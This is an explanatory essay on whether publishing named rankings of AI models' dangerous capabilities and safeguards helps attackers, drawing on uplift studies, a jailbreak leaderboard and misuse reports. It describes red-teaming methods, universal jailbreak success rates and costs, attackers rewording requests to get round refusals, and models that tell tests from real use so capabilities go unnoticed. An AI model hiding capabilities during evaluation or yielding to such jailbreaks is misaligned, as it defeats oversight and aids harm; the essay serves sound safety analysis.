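# Does publishing AI model risk rankings help malicious users?

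## What AI risk evaluations measure and why publishing them is disputed

An AI risk evaluation is a test of how much an AI model could contribute to serious harm, such as a biological attack or a break-in to a computer network. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes, companies and academic groups run their own. Publishing a named model's score can help customers choose a safer product, show regulators which developers have fallen behind and give those developers a reason to catch up. It may also help a person who wants to do harm decide which model to try. The dispute is sharpest over rankings, which order several named models by their scores on one test.

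### Dangerous capability and the strength of safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do in a dangerous field. Refusals would hide this, so testers often use a version with fewer protections than the public one. In April 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the service's filter for biological content turned off. It found that the models outscored the human experts on its knowledge tests.

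A safeguard evaluation measures how reliably a model and its filters refuse harmful requests. Some safeguards are trained into the model, and others are separate programs that monitor the conversation and block dangerous output. Testers may send harmful requests in plain words or use a jailbreak, an input meant to get a model to answer a request its safeguards should refuse, and the choice affects the score. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same requests in both forms, and the average share of unsafe responses rose from about 11% for plain requests to about 19% for jailbreaks.

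SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which covers 52 models, counts both answers to prompts that a model should refuse and refusals of prompts it should answer, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on refusal rate alone. One set of prompts concerns material that models should refuse to give anyone. A second set of 149 prompts concerns research with both beneficial and harmful uses, which models should keep from the general public but may discuss with verified researchers. A third set of 144 prompts comes close to risky topics but is harmless, and models should answer all of them.

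Safeguards also depend on how the developer releases the model. People reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can strengthen the safeguards and monitor users. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw or repair the copies. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals that a developer has trained into such a model.

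### Why a capability ranking and a refusal ranking can disagree

Two invented models show why neither measure is enough alone.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions it answers correctly when it does not refuse | 80% | 30% |
| Requests it refuses | 95% | 20% |
| Chance that a single request gets correct help | 4% | 24% |

The bottom row assumes that the two rates are independent, meaning that a model is equally likely to refuse questions it would get right and questions it would get wrong. Model A answers 5% of requests and gets 80% of those right, so it gives correct help 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.80). Model B answers 80% and gets 30% of those right, so it gives correct help 24% of the time (0.80 × 0.30). Someone who asks once is therefore six times as likely to get correct help from B as from A. A capability ranking lists A as the most dangerous model, while a refusal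 ranking lists B.

Real models may well break the assumption, for instance if a filter catches the most specific questions most reliably, but B's figure would still be higher than A's. Suppose the 80% and 30% are the scores A and B would get on the full set of questions if they never refused. A's figure cannot rise above 5%, because A answers only 5% of requests. B refuses 20% of requests, so even if it would have answered every refused question correctly, its figure would fall only from 30% to 10%.

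A jailbreak does reverse the order. If an attacker can switch off all refusals, A gives correct help 80% of the time and B only 30%. This worry is realistic, because the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the protections against biological misuse on one leading system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. So the refusal rate is most informative about casual users, and the capability score matters more as an attacker's skill and patience grow.

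Pairs like A and B are plausible because capable models do not reliably have strong safeguards. The institute compared models' scores on a general science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Test scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and developers' effort on defences seemed to matter much more. The test did not measure dangerous knowledge specifically, so the figure is only a rough guide when models are ranked on weapons-related questions.

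### The usual forms of test

The most common evaluations are question benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions and software marks the answers. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, counted the biological tests in developers' reports and found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The questions can be very hard. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Benchmarks are well suited to rankings because they cost little to repeat, and Ho and Berg considered them the only kind of test that allowed easy numerical comparison between developers.

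In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model. Unlike a fixed list of questions, they can adapt to what the model does, and they may find weaknesses that question writers didn't anticipate. Their results are harder to compare, because a team may fail to break a safeguard because it lacked skill or time.

Controlled studies with human participants come closest to measuring the risk people worry about. They measure uplift, which is how much access to a model increases a person's chance of causing harm. In an early example, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and randomly gave half of each group access to both GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for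 experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse risky questions, so their results reflect the model's capability and are weak evidence about the public product.

Later studies are larger and stricter. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had 527 non-experts draft plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used a model from the start, a second worked without it, and a third worked without it on one day and revised with it on the next. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of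 the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions. The main finding was that results differed by type of weapon, which a single overall score would have hidden.

The meaning of uplift can depend on the comparison. OpenAI compared its model with the internet, while the trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared a new model, Beam, with a rival called Kimi K3. The Beam trial therefore estimated what Beam would add for a novice who could already use Kimi K3, which could be nothing even if both models were dangerous. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and did not reach statistical significance. Likewise, the uplift from publishing a ranking is whatever the ranking adds for an attacker who could already use every model on it. None of these studies measured that.

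### What the results can show about real harm

In the February 2026 study *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus. All had internet access, and about half also had leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Of the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference well within chance. But the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with both no benefit and more than a doubling.

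Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices only on computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The novices answered difficult biology questions and solved longer problems, with up to 13 hours for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

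*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two results, suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital work than for laboratory work. This is the most natural reading, but the two studies used different tasks and recruited different people, so the gap between their results may partly reflect those differences. Both studies also used models from 2025. Newer models are considerably stronger, so the weak laboratory result may not apply to them. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it did not give figures that would allow a comparison with the trial by Hong and colleagues.

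Benchmark scores are even harder to translate into risk. Ho and Berg argued that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions do not test hands-on skill or access to equipment. However, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or testers who did not draw out its full ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

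Refusal scores have a similar gap, because a model that complies with a harmful request may give an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not follow. Human studies avoid part of this problem but cannot let anyone carry out an attack, so the experts who graded plans for Gupta and colleagues had to estimate the chance of success. A ranking therefore shows how models compare on one test. It may be a useful clue to the danger each model poses in the world, but the order could change with a different test, a more skilled attacker or a task that requires laboratory work.

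### How a ranking differs from a recipe

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), supplied much of the vocabulary for this dispute. It defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information, and distinguishes several kinds by what is communicated. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader could develop without the details. An attention hazard arises when publicity points people to a harmful option they had overlooked, which can happen even when the underlying facts are already public. Bostrom reasoned that an adversary faces "a vast search task" because there are countless ways to do harm, and that singling out the most promising options shortens the search.

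A ranking of models is mainly an attention hazard, because it shows readers where to look. It lacks the instructions that would make a weapon recipe a data hazard. Someone who learns that Model B refuses less often than Model A still has to know what to ask, judge whether the answer is right and do the physical work, so the ranking saves them at most the effort of finding B. The category doesn't fit perfectly, since Bostrom had in mind facts that people already "know", and a refusal score may be unknown until somebody runs the test.

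Some researchers have acted on this concern. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried out a set of biological test questions on one model and withheld its name. They explained that the model refused so little that publicising its performance could be an information hazard. They did disclose that it was open-source and that its general benchmark scores were comparable to those of leading closed models. Readers therefore learned that a capable model with weak safeguards existed, but not which model it was.

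Concealing information can also be hazardous, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the secret is valuable. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious such harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. His typology helps identify harms a ranking might cause, but it cannot settle whether to publish one.

### What a publisher can release

A publisher can release some parts of an evaluation and keep back others:

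- A general finding, such as that safeguards are improving faster in biology than elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute published mostly trends of this kind and stated that it did not intend to compare specific models or developers.
- The names of the models. A score with a name attached is a per-model result, and per-model results from one test, put in order, make a ranking. A publisher who wants to avoid this can give a pooled result, a score averaged over several models so that no single model's score is visible.
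- Scores by type of harm. Maple and colleagues gave an overall grade for each model, but pooled the scores for each type of harm, partly because they could not yet attach reliable margins of error to the finer results.
- Methods, including who took part, how the testers marked the answers and what score would have caused alarm.
- Test questions. OpenAI kept back its list of tasks because of the hazard. There is also a purely scientific reason for doing so, since developers can train a model on public questions and raise its score without making it any safer.

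Information hazards do not explain every omission. Ho and Berg found that developers' reports often left out important details that seemed harmless, such as the range of possible scores on a test. In the most extreme case described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a developer lets outsiders review its models but does not disclose that the review took place. Announcing only that a review happened offers some reassurance, but the public still cannot judge whether the developer fixed what the reviewers found.

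There are three main positions on publishing rankings. The first is that publishers should withhold them, because a list of weakly protected models could steer attackers towards those models. The second is that publishers should release them, because anyone can already compare public models easily, so a ranking adds little for attackers while being quite useful to everyone else. The third is tiered disclosure, in which publishers release some results to everyone and give more sensitive ones only to selected readers. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) proposed a similar approach for detailed models of how AI could cause harm.

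## How a published ranking could help an attacker

The main argument against publishing rankings is that attackers can choose which model to use. If one model refuses a request, they can take it to another, however strong the first model's safeguards are. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, argues that an attacker who meets a refusal will probably try several models until they give up, are noticed by security staff, or find a model weak enough to break. FAR.AI treated this as a reason to publish a ranking, since the safety of the whole system depends heavily on its weakest models. But a ranking could also help the attacker find a weak model before they give up or are noticed.

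### The model-choice argument

Suppose someone wants help with a task that every model ought to refuse, but doesn't know which models will. They try one, perhaps the most famous, and it refuses. Trying another takes money, because developers charge for heavy use, and time, because getting past safeguards can take many attempts. Each attempt also leaves a record with a company that may be looking for this behaviour. The expense, time and risk of being caught grow with each model tried. Some attackers will give up, and developers will catch others, before they reach a model that would have helped.

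A ranking that identifies the weakest model lets an attacker start with it. This can save at most the effort and risk of searching for that model, and an attacker who would have chosen it anyway saves nothing.

A ranking saves an attacker much effort only if models differ a lot. The attacker would succeed with the first model tried if all were equally weak, and would have no weak model to find if all were equally strong.

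A ranking also helps only attackers who don't already know how the models differ. Criminals discuss AI models in online forums, and other public rankings exist, so many attackers may already know roughly which models to use.

A ranking helps an attacker only if it is accurate for what that attacker wants to do. A model can be weak on computer attacks and strong on biology, and a test that uses simple jailbreaks may be a poor guide to what an expert could do. A ranking based only on refusals can mislead a skilled attacker, as in the earlier example of Models A and B.

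Finally, the weakness has to last long enough for an attacker to read about it and use it. If the developer fixes the model within days, the ranking will be mostly out of date.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The best evidence that models differ comes from FAR.AI's own tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the leading closed model from each of four developers as of the week of 13 July 2026. The researchers assembled 1,500 jailbreaks, mostly from publicly known components. Software combined the components at random for 1,000 of them, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. The researchers tested all four models with the same set in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

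Running every jailbreak on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers used short trials to discard the failures. They tested each jailbreak on 8 harmful requests in a field and then on 24 more. Jailbreaks that succeeded on at least half of the requests each time were tested on the full set of 72. A jailbreak counted as universal for a model if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field, or 54 of the 72. A universal jailbreak can therefore be reused within that field, but it may not work on other models or in other fields.

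| | Weakest model | Second-weakest model | Each of the two strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Above an estimated $14,000 |

The figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound, because the researchers found no universal jailbreak in either and so could not calculate an average cost. They estimated with 95% confidence that, if one existed, an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much to find it. A different method might find one more cheaply. The tests also left out jailbreaks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more powerful. According to FAR.AI, a model that fails its minimum standard has security behind the state of the art, but passing does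 not guarantee that the model is secure.

The dollar figures also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, and they depend heavily on how they are calculated. For the weakest model, the announcement gave a cost of only $24 in the cyber field. The technical report also estimated the cost to an attacker who tests one jailbreak at a time and then confirms that it is reliable. That estimate was $206 for the same model and field. Cyberattacks were the cheapest field for that model by the first method, but the most expensive of the four breakable fields by the second. The order of the models was the same under both methods, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar figures.

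Grading errors are unlikely to have changed the order either. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic grading with human judgements of 600 responses, and found that it missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes. The true number of successes was therefore probably higher than reported. A more important limitation for this question is that nobody checked whether the answers were correct, only whether they were specific, relevant and detailed. The researchers cited recent research in which jailbroken models kept most of their ability, so many of the answers were probably useful, but they didn't measure this.

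The models differed greatly in four of the five fields. The exception was biology, one of the fields that cause the most concern about publishing. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, so an attacker interested in biological weapons would have learned nothing from this part of the results about which model to try first. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, discussed this pattern in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that developers had started with biology, that their voluntary commitments had focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to develop.

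Weaknesses in fields other than biology may well remain when a developer releases a new model. Timm and colleagues compared the weakest model with its previous version. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older version and none were on the newer one, but in the other four fields the newer version was about as weak or weaker.

Part of the reason may be that warnings do not always reach anyone who will act on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reported that only two leading developers offered a specific way to report jailbreaks. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed another developer about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. A developer that responds promptly can usually block a particular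 jailbreak. But a ranking reflects the general state of a model's defences, and the strongest defences in FAR.AI's tests had taken more than a year to build.

A highly ranked model can also turn out to be vulnerable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests to help with cyberattacks. An attacker who relied on the leaderboard would have ruled that model out too quickly.

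### How much money a ranking could save

An attacker who has the same software but does not know how the four models rank might spend equally on all of them. Based on FAR.AI's figures, the attack on the weakest model would succeed after about $58, by which point the attacker would have spent about $232 in total (4 × $58). With the ranking, the attacker could target only the weakest model and save about $174.

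This slightly exaggerates the saving, because the second-weakest model might break first. Suppose each dollar has a 1 in 58 chance of success on the weakest model and a 1 in 278 chance on the second-weakest. Spending one dollar on each then gives a combined chance of about 0.021, so the attacker succeeds, on average, after spending about $48 per model, or $192 in all. The ranking then saves about $134.

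The saving is larger under the higher cost estimates for an attacker who tests one jailbreak at a time. These estimates range from $102 to $206 on the weakest model, depending on the field. Without the ranking, the attacker would waste three times that amount, or $306 to $618. In biology the ranking saves nothing because it does not identify a weaker model.

An attacker who tries the models one after another could waste more. If two models are weak and two are strong, an attacker trying them in random order would meet one strong model before the first weak one a third of the time, two a sixth of the time, and none half the time, for an average of two thirds of a strong model. Someone who gives up on each model after $300 would therefore waste about $200 on strong models on average, and someone who spends $14,000 on each before moving on would waste about $9,300. But it would be strange to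 spend that much on one model when others are available, and an attacker does not need a ranking to see that it is time to try another.

Skilled attackers may care more about time. Gleave said a determined expert could take weeks to break the strongest models. If an expert gave each strong model two weeks before moving on, they would lose about nine days on average. Weak models would take them very little time, since 77% of the expert combinations in FAR.AI's tests were universal against the weakest model in at least one field. A ranking might therefore help an expert by saving a week or two of work, though a patient attacker could manage without it.

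These sums all seem small compared with the effort a serious attack takes. If a ranking saved an attacker only money, the case against publishing it would be weak.

### How much risk of detection a ranking could remove

The more important benefit to an attacker may be lower risk. Each request to a closed model gives its developer a chance to notice the misuse, and a refusal may lead the attacker to give up. Suppose there are two weak models, which always help, and two strong ones, and an attacker without a ranking tries them in random order. Each strong model the attacker tries has a 30% chance of ending the attempt, because the developer catches the attacker or the attacker gives up. The 30% is illustrative, since no study has measured it.

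Half the time, the attacker tries a weak model first and succeeds at once. A third of the time, there is exactly one strong model in the way, and the attacker has a 70% chance of getting past it. In the remaining sixth of cases both strong models come first, and the chance of getting past both is 49% (0.70 × 0.70). The overall chance of reaching a weak model is therefore:

0.500 + (0.333 × 0.70) + (0.167 × 0.49) ≈ 0.815, or about 82%.

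With an accurate ranking the attacker goes straight to a weak model, and the chance rises to 100%. The gain is about 18 percentage points. How large it is depends almost entirely on the figure of 30%:

| Chance that each strong model ends the attempt | Chance of reaching a weak model without a ranking | Gain from an accurate ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | 0.7 points |
| 10% | 93.5% | 6.5 points |
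| 30% | 81.5% | 18.5 points |
| 50% | 70.8% | 29.2 points |
| 100% | 50.0% | 50.0 points |

When the risk of being stopped by a strong model is small, the ranking raises an attacker's chance of success by about two thirds of that risk, because an attacker without the ranking tries an average of 0.67 strong models before reaching a weak one. Even if strong models stopped every attacker, the ranking could only double the chance of success, from 50% to 100%.

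At a 30% risk of detection, the avoided risk matters more than the $174 saving if the attacker values success at more than about $940 ($174 ÷ 0.185), as anyone planning a serious attack presumably does. At a 1% risk, the threshold is about $26,000. Many attackers would still exceed it, but the gain is less than one percentage point, which is too small to matter much. So the main benefit to a serious attacker is avoided detection, unless the risk of detection is so low that the ranking is of little use at all.

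A ranking is most useful to attackers when weak models are rare. With the risk still at 30%, an attacker without a ranking reaches a weak model 63% of the time if one of the four models is weak, and 92.5% of the time if three are. If most developers improved their safeguards and one did not, naming that one would save attackers more searching than naming a weak model does today.

An attacker who already knows something about the models gains less from a ranking. If the attacker's first guess is right 80% of the time, and they choose at random after a wrong guess, they already reach a weak model about 93% of the time, so a perfect ranking adds only 7 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that using a weak model carries no risk, which may be wrong because the developer of an easily jailbroken model may still monitor accounts. If using a weak model also carried a 30% risk, the attacker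 would succeed 57% of the time without the ranking and 70% with it.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, so there is clearly some risk. But that number cannot be turned into a probability, because nobody knows how many accounts Anthropic missed.

A ban is also much less serious than an arrest. Gleave considered account bans a weak defence at present because new access is cheap to buy from resellers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group linked to China that tried to automate the registration of premium accounts, and another that pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Losing an account costs groups like these little. Suppose that 20 points of the 30% are bans the attacker can get round, and the other 10 are bans that make the attacker give up. The true risk is then 10%, and the gain from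 a ranking falls to 6.5 points.

In the cases described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic passed intelligence to authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. An attacker who tries a closely monitored model may therefore face scrutiny even after the account is banned. This would matter most to people with a lot to lose, and less to someone working for a government that approves of the attack.

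The evidence suggests that 30% is too high for well-organised groups. It could be too low for a casual user, who may give up after one or two refusals. If so, a ranking would make the most difference to the least persistent attackers. They are probably also the least able to carry out a complicated attack, but there may be many of them, and some harms need little skill.

### Drawing attention to a weak model

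The calculations cover only people who have already decided to look for a weak model. A ranking could also give other people the idea of looking, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

The standard historical example is a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. He wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how simple they were to produce. Those warnings were meant to prevent attacks and revealed no technical details. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019) discusses hazards of this kind. FAR.AI's announcement has something in common with the warnings, since it publicly named two leading models that were cheap to break.

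The usual reply is that AI misuse is already widely reported. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) covered Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations. A month earlier, Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) described state-linked groups combining products from different companies. In August 2026 the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Nigerian terrorist group was using AI in its routine operations and working around safeguards. Al-Zawahiri was writing about a whole class of weapon that his group had overlooked, but few would-be attackers in 2026 are likely to have overlooked AI.

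This reply is convincing about the general idea, but a ranking contains more than that. News stories about misuse usually name the product that was used, which need not be the one with the weakest safeguards. The Fortune story, for example, describes a tool whose developer detected the attackers, which gives another attacker little reason to choose it. A ranking compares products on the quality an attacker cares about.

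A ranking probably draws more new attention to a weak model if the model is not already well known. FAR.AI tested leading products from four prominent companies, and an attacker would probably think of most of them without help. The hazard would be greater with a capable but obscure model. That may justify Ackerman and colleagues' decision to withhold the name of the model they tested more than it would justify withholding the names of famous ones.

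Publicity could also prompt people who have already tried and failed to try again. Someone who gets refusals from a popular chatbot might conclude that all AI models are similar and stop there. A headline that some models cost less than $300 to break would correct this mistake. The detection calculation already counts such people among those who give up at a strong model, so the 18 points include the ranking's benefit to them, and adding a separate attention hazard would count it twice. The calculation leaves out only people who would never have tried any model, and there is no good estimate of how many of them a ranking would recruit.

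### How attackers choose models in practice

If the model-choice argument is right, attackers should move to a weaker model when a stronger one refuses. Developers have reported that many attackers use more than one model, but often for other reasons.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company was increasingly finding attackers who used several models. It concluded that the same people were behind an influence operation it had shut down and another that Anthropic had exposed. A campaign that probably originated in Russia used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for other companies' video models. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for deceptive emails and asked it about further automation with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Most of this looks like using different tools for different jobs, since someone who wants a video needs a video model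 however strong the text model's safeguards are.

Attackers do not always switch models after a refusal. When ChatGPT refused direct requests from a Russian-speaking malware developer, the developer asked it for individual pieces of code that had innocent uses. Anthropic described something similar in a Russian propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic. Claude refused to name real people as militants, and the operator switched to a version that cited anonymous sources. The simple version of the model-choice argument does not account for attackers changing their requests. If they can often get what they need this way from a model with strong safeguards, they have less reason to search for one with weak safeguards, and a ranking is less useful to them.

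OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the closest documented case to the predicted behaviour. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned local copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used them.

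This shows that a refusal by one developer may not stop a determined organisation. It doesn't show that the organisation found a weaker model to do the planning, since people could have done the planning themselves. The user described a programme with hundreds of staff, and a group that large can easily test a few models without a ranking. The campaign also seems to have attracted almost no genuine attention online.

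Access often seems to matter as much to attackers as safeguards do. OpenAI does not allow people in China to use its models, yet OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based there, that used VPNs to get round the restriction. Anthropic found criminals who stole companies' access keys during break-ins and then used those companies' AI accounts to run further attacks. One hacker who targeted European political parties ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys. Attackers who rely on stolen keys may use whichever model the keys unlock.

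Attackers may not know which model they are using. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A ranking would not have helped customers who didn't know which model they were using.

Some attackers look for the strongest model available. Anthropic described a criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated aim of accessing an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed. An attacker like this would presumably be more interested in a capability ranking than a safeguard ranking, though the ideal target would be a capable model with weak safeguards.

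In criminal forum threads that mentioned legal AI products, ChatGPT appeared in 52.5%, DeepSeek in 27.9%, Claude in 19.7% and Grok in 18.0%, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. Some threads mentioned more than one product. ChatGPT's lead seems to reflect its general popularity more than a careful search for weak safeguards. But the figures are only a rough guide to what criminals use, because people posting may mention a model to complain about it.

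Some people on the same forums do look for models with fewer restrictions. Participants told each other about models they could run on their own computers, with more privacy and fewer built-in limits. The security company ReliaQuest found that criminals were concentrating on manipulating mainstream models or moving to open-weight ones with fewer safeguards, and that a market had developed for jailbreaks and discounted accounts. In 2025, The Record reported on two "uncensored" tools for sale on a criminal forum, built on Grok and on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. This was well before FAR.AI published its leaderboard, so the sellers had found suitable models without it.

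Open-weight models limit how much a ranking of closed models can help an attacker. Gleave said that FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. An attacker who knows this already has a reliable fallback that no developer monitors. The ranking helps only as far as a weakly safeguarded closed model is more capable or convenient than the best open-weight one. This advantage could be considerable for difficult tasks, but it is smaller than the difference between getting help and getting none.

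The most detailed evidence about a terrorist group's use of AI comes from Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram in 2025 and 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary of her findings, both factions used several leading models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Later models from some of these developers resisted FAR.AI's tests, while later models from others did not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave noted that the group was reportedly training its members in jailbreaking. In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich called for tests against trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back".

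A group that uses six models and shares what it learns can work out for itself which are most helpful, though it might find a published ranking convenient, particularly after new models come out. This fits the detection calculation, in which persistent attackers gain least from a ranking.

None of the cases described here involves an attacker who used a published safety ranking to choose a model. The risk is plausible, but so far it rests on reasoning about what attackers would do.

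The absence of a case is weak evidence that the risk is small. FAR.AI released its leaderboard on 29 July 2026, and almost all the activity in these reports happened before then. Developers also see only what people type into their own models, so they usually cannot tell what somebody read beforehand. If an attacker goes straight to a weak model, the developers of the strong ones will have no record of it. Interviews like Juelich's are better suited to the question because a researcher can ask former members why they chose one model over another.

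## The case that public models are already easy to compare

The usual reply to the model-choice argument is that attackers could find out most of what a ranking shows without it. Anyone can test a public model by typing requests into it, and several organisations already publish comparisons. Some capable open-weight models also refuse very little, so an attacker may not care which closed model has the weakest safeguards.

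### Testing models directly

Recognising a refusal takes no training, so users can quickly find large differences between models by sending them plain requests. Suppose one model refuses 95% of requests in some field and another refuses 50%, and each request is an independent trial. Someone who sends five requests to each has a 97% chance of getting at least one answer from the second model (1 − 0.5⁵) and a 23% chance from the first (1 − 0.95⁵).

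A test like this also shows whether a model will answer the attacker's own question, while a ranking gives only an average over questions that somebody else wrote. In biology, the average still seems to be a fairly good guide. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the paper on SecureBio's refusal test, found that strict models mostly refused everything that permissive models refused, and more. A few models refused a more unusual mix, so the average could still mislead an attacker with one particular question.

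Resistance to jailbreaks is harder to test. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, runs public contests in which people try to break them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants, and 1,179 of them (about 26%) broke a model at least once. These people chose to enter and could win prizes, so the general public would probably do worse.

Even with jailbreaks, large differences show up after fairly few attempts. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, which covered 24 models, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break and 11.4% against the easiest. If attempts are independent, ten of them would break the easiest model 70% of the time and the hardest 3% of the time. Telling a 3% success rate from a 6% one with reasonable confidence takes far more, about 750 attempts on each model. But an attacker has little reason to measure so small a difference,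 since the first model would break after about 33 attempts on average and the second after about 17.

### Comparisons published by December 2026

FAR.AI's leaderboard was one of at least six public comparisons of safeguards that named models or products. SecureBio put its BioTIER results on a public tracker, and Gray Swan publishes a separate report on each model it tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for customers, launched a Safety Index on 1 December and described it in *Toward a safer future* (2026). In March the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN released a test of ten chatbots, which GMA Network covered in *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the sixth, the Systemic Risk Index from the group EuroSafeAI.

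| Comparison | Test | Coverage | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | 542 plain biology prompts, of which models should refuse 398 and answer 144 | 52 models | Share of each set handled correctly |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | 17 benchmarks, including jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons | 54 models on each of those two weapons tests | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
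| Safety Index | Five evaluations with harmful and harmless requests, some using common jailbreak techniques | 56 models | Combined score, weighted towards refusals |
| CCDH and CNN | Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys who ask for help with violent attacks | 10 chatbots | How often each chatbot helped |
| Systemic Risk Index | 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, reworded and placed in realistic scenarios | 18 models | Scores and letter grades |

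BioTIER gives the most detailed picture of how models respond to biology prompts. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts, and the researchers sent each one to every model ten times. Three other AI models voted on whether a response contained what the user asked for. On the prompts that models should refuse, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, and the highest rate for an open-weight model was 47.1%. SecureBio shares the prompts only with developers and verified researchers, but its charts name every model.

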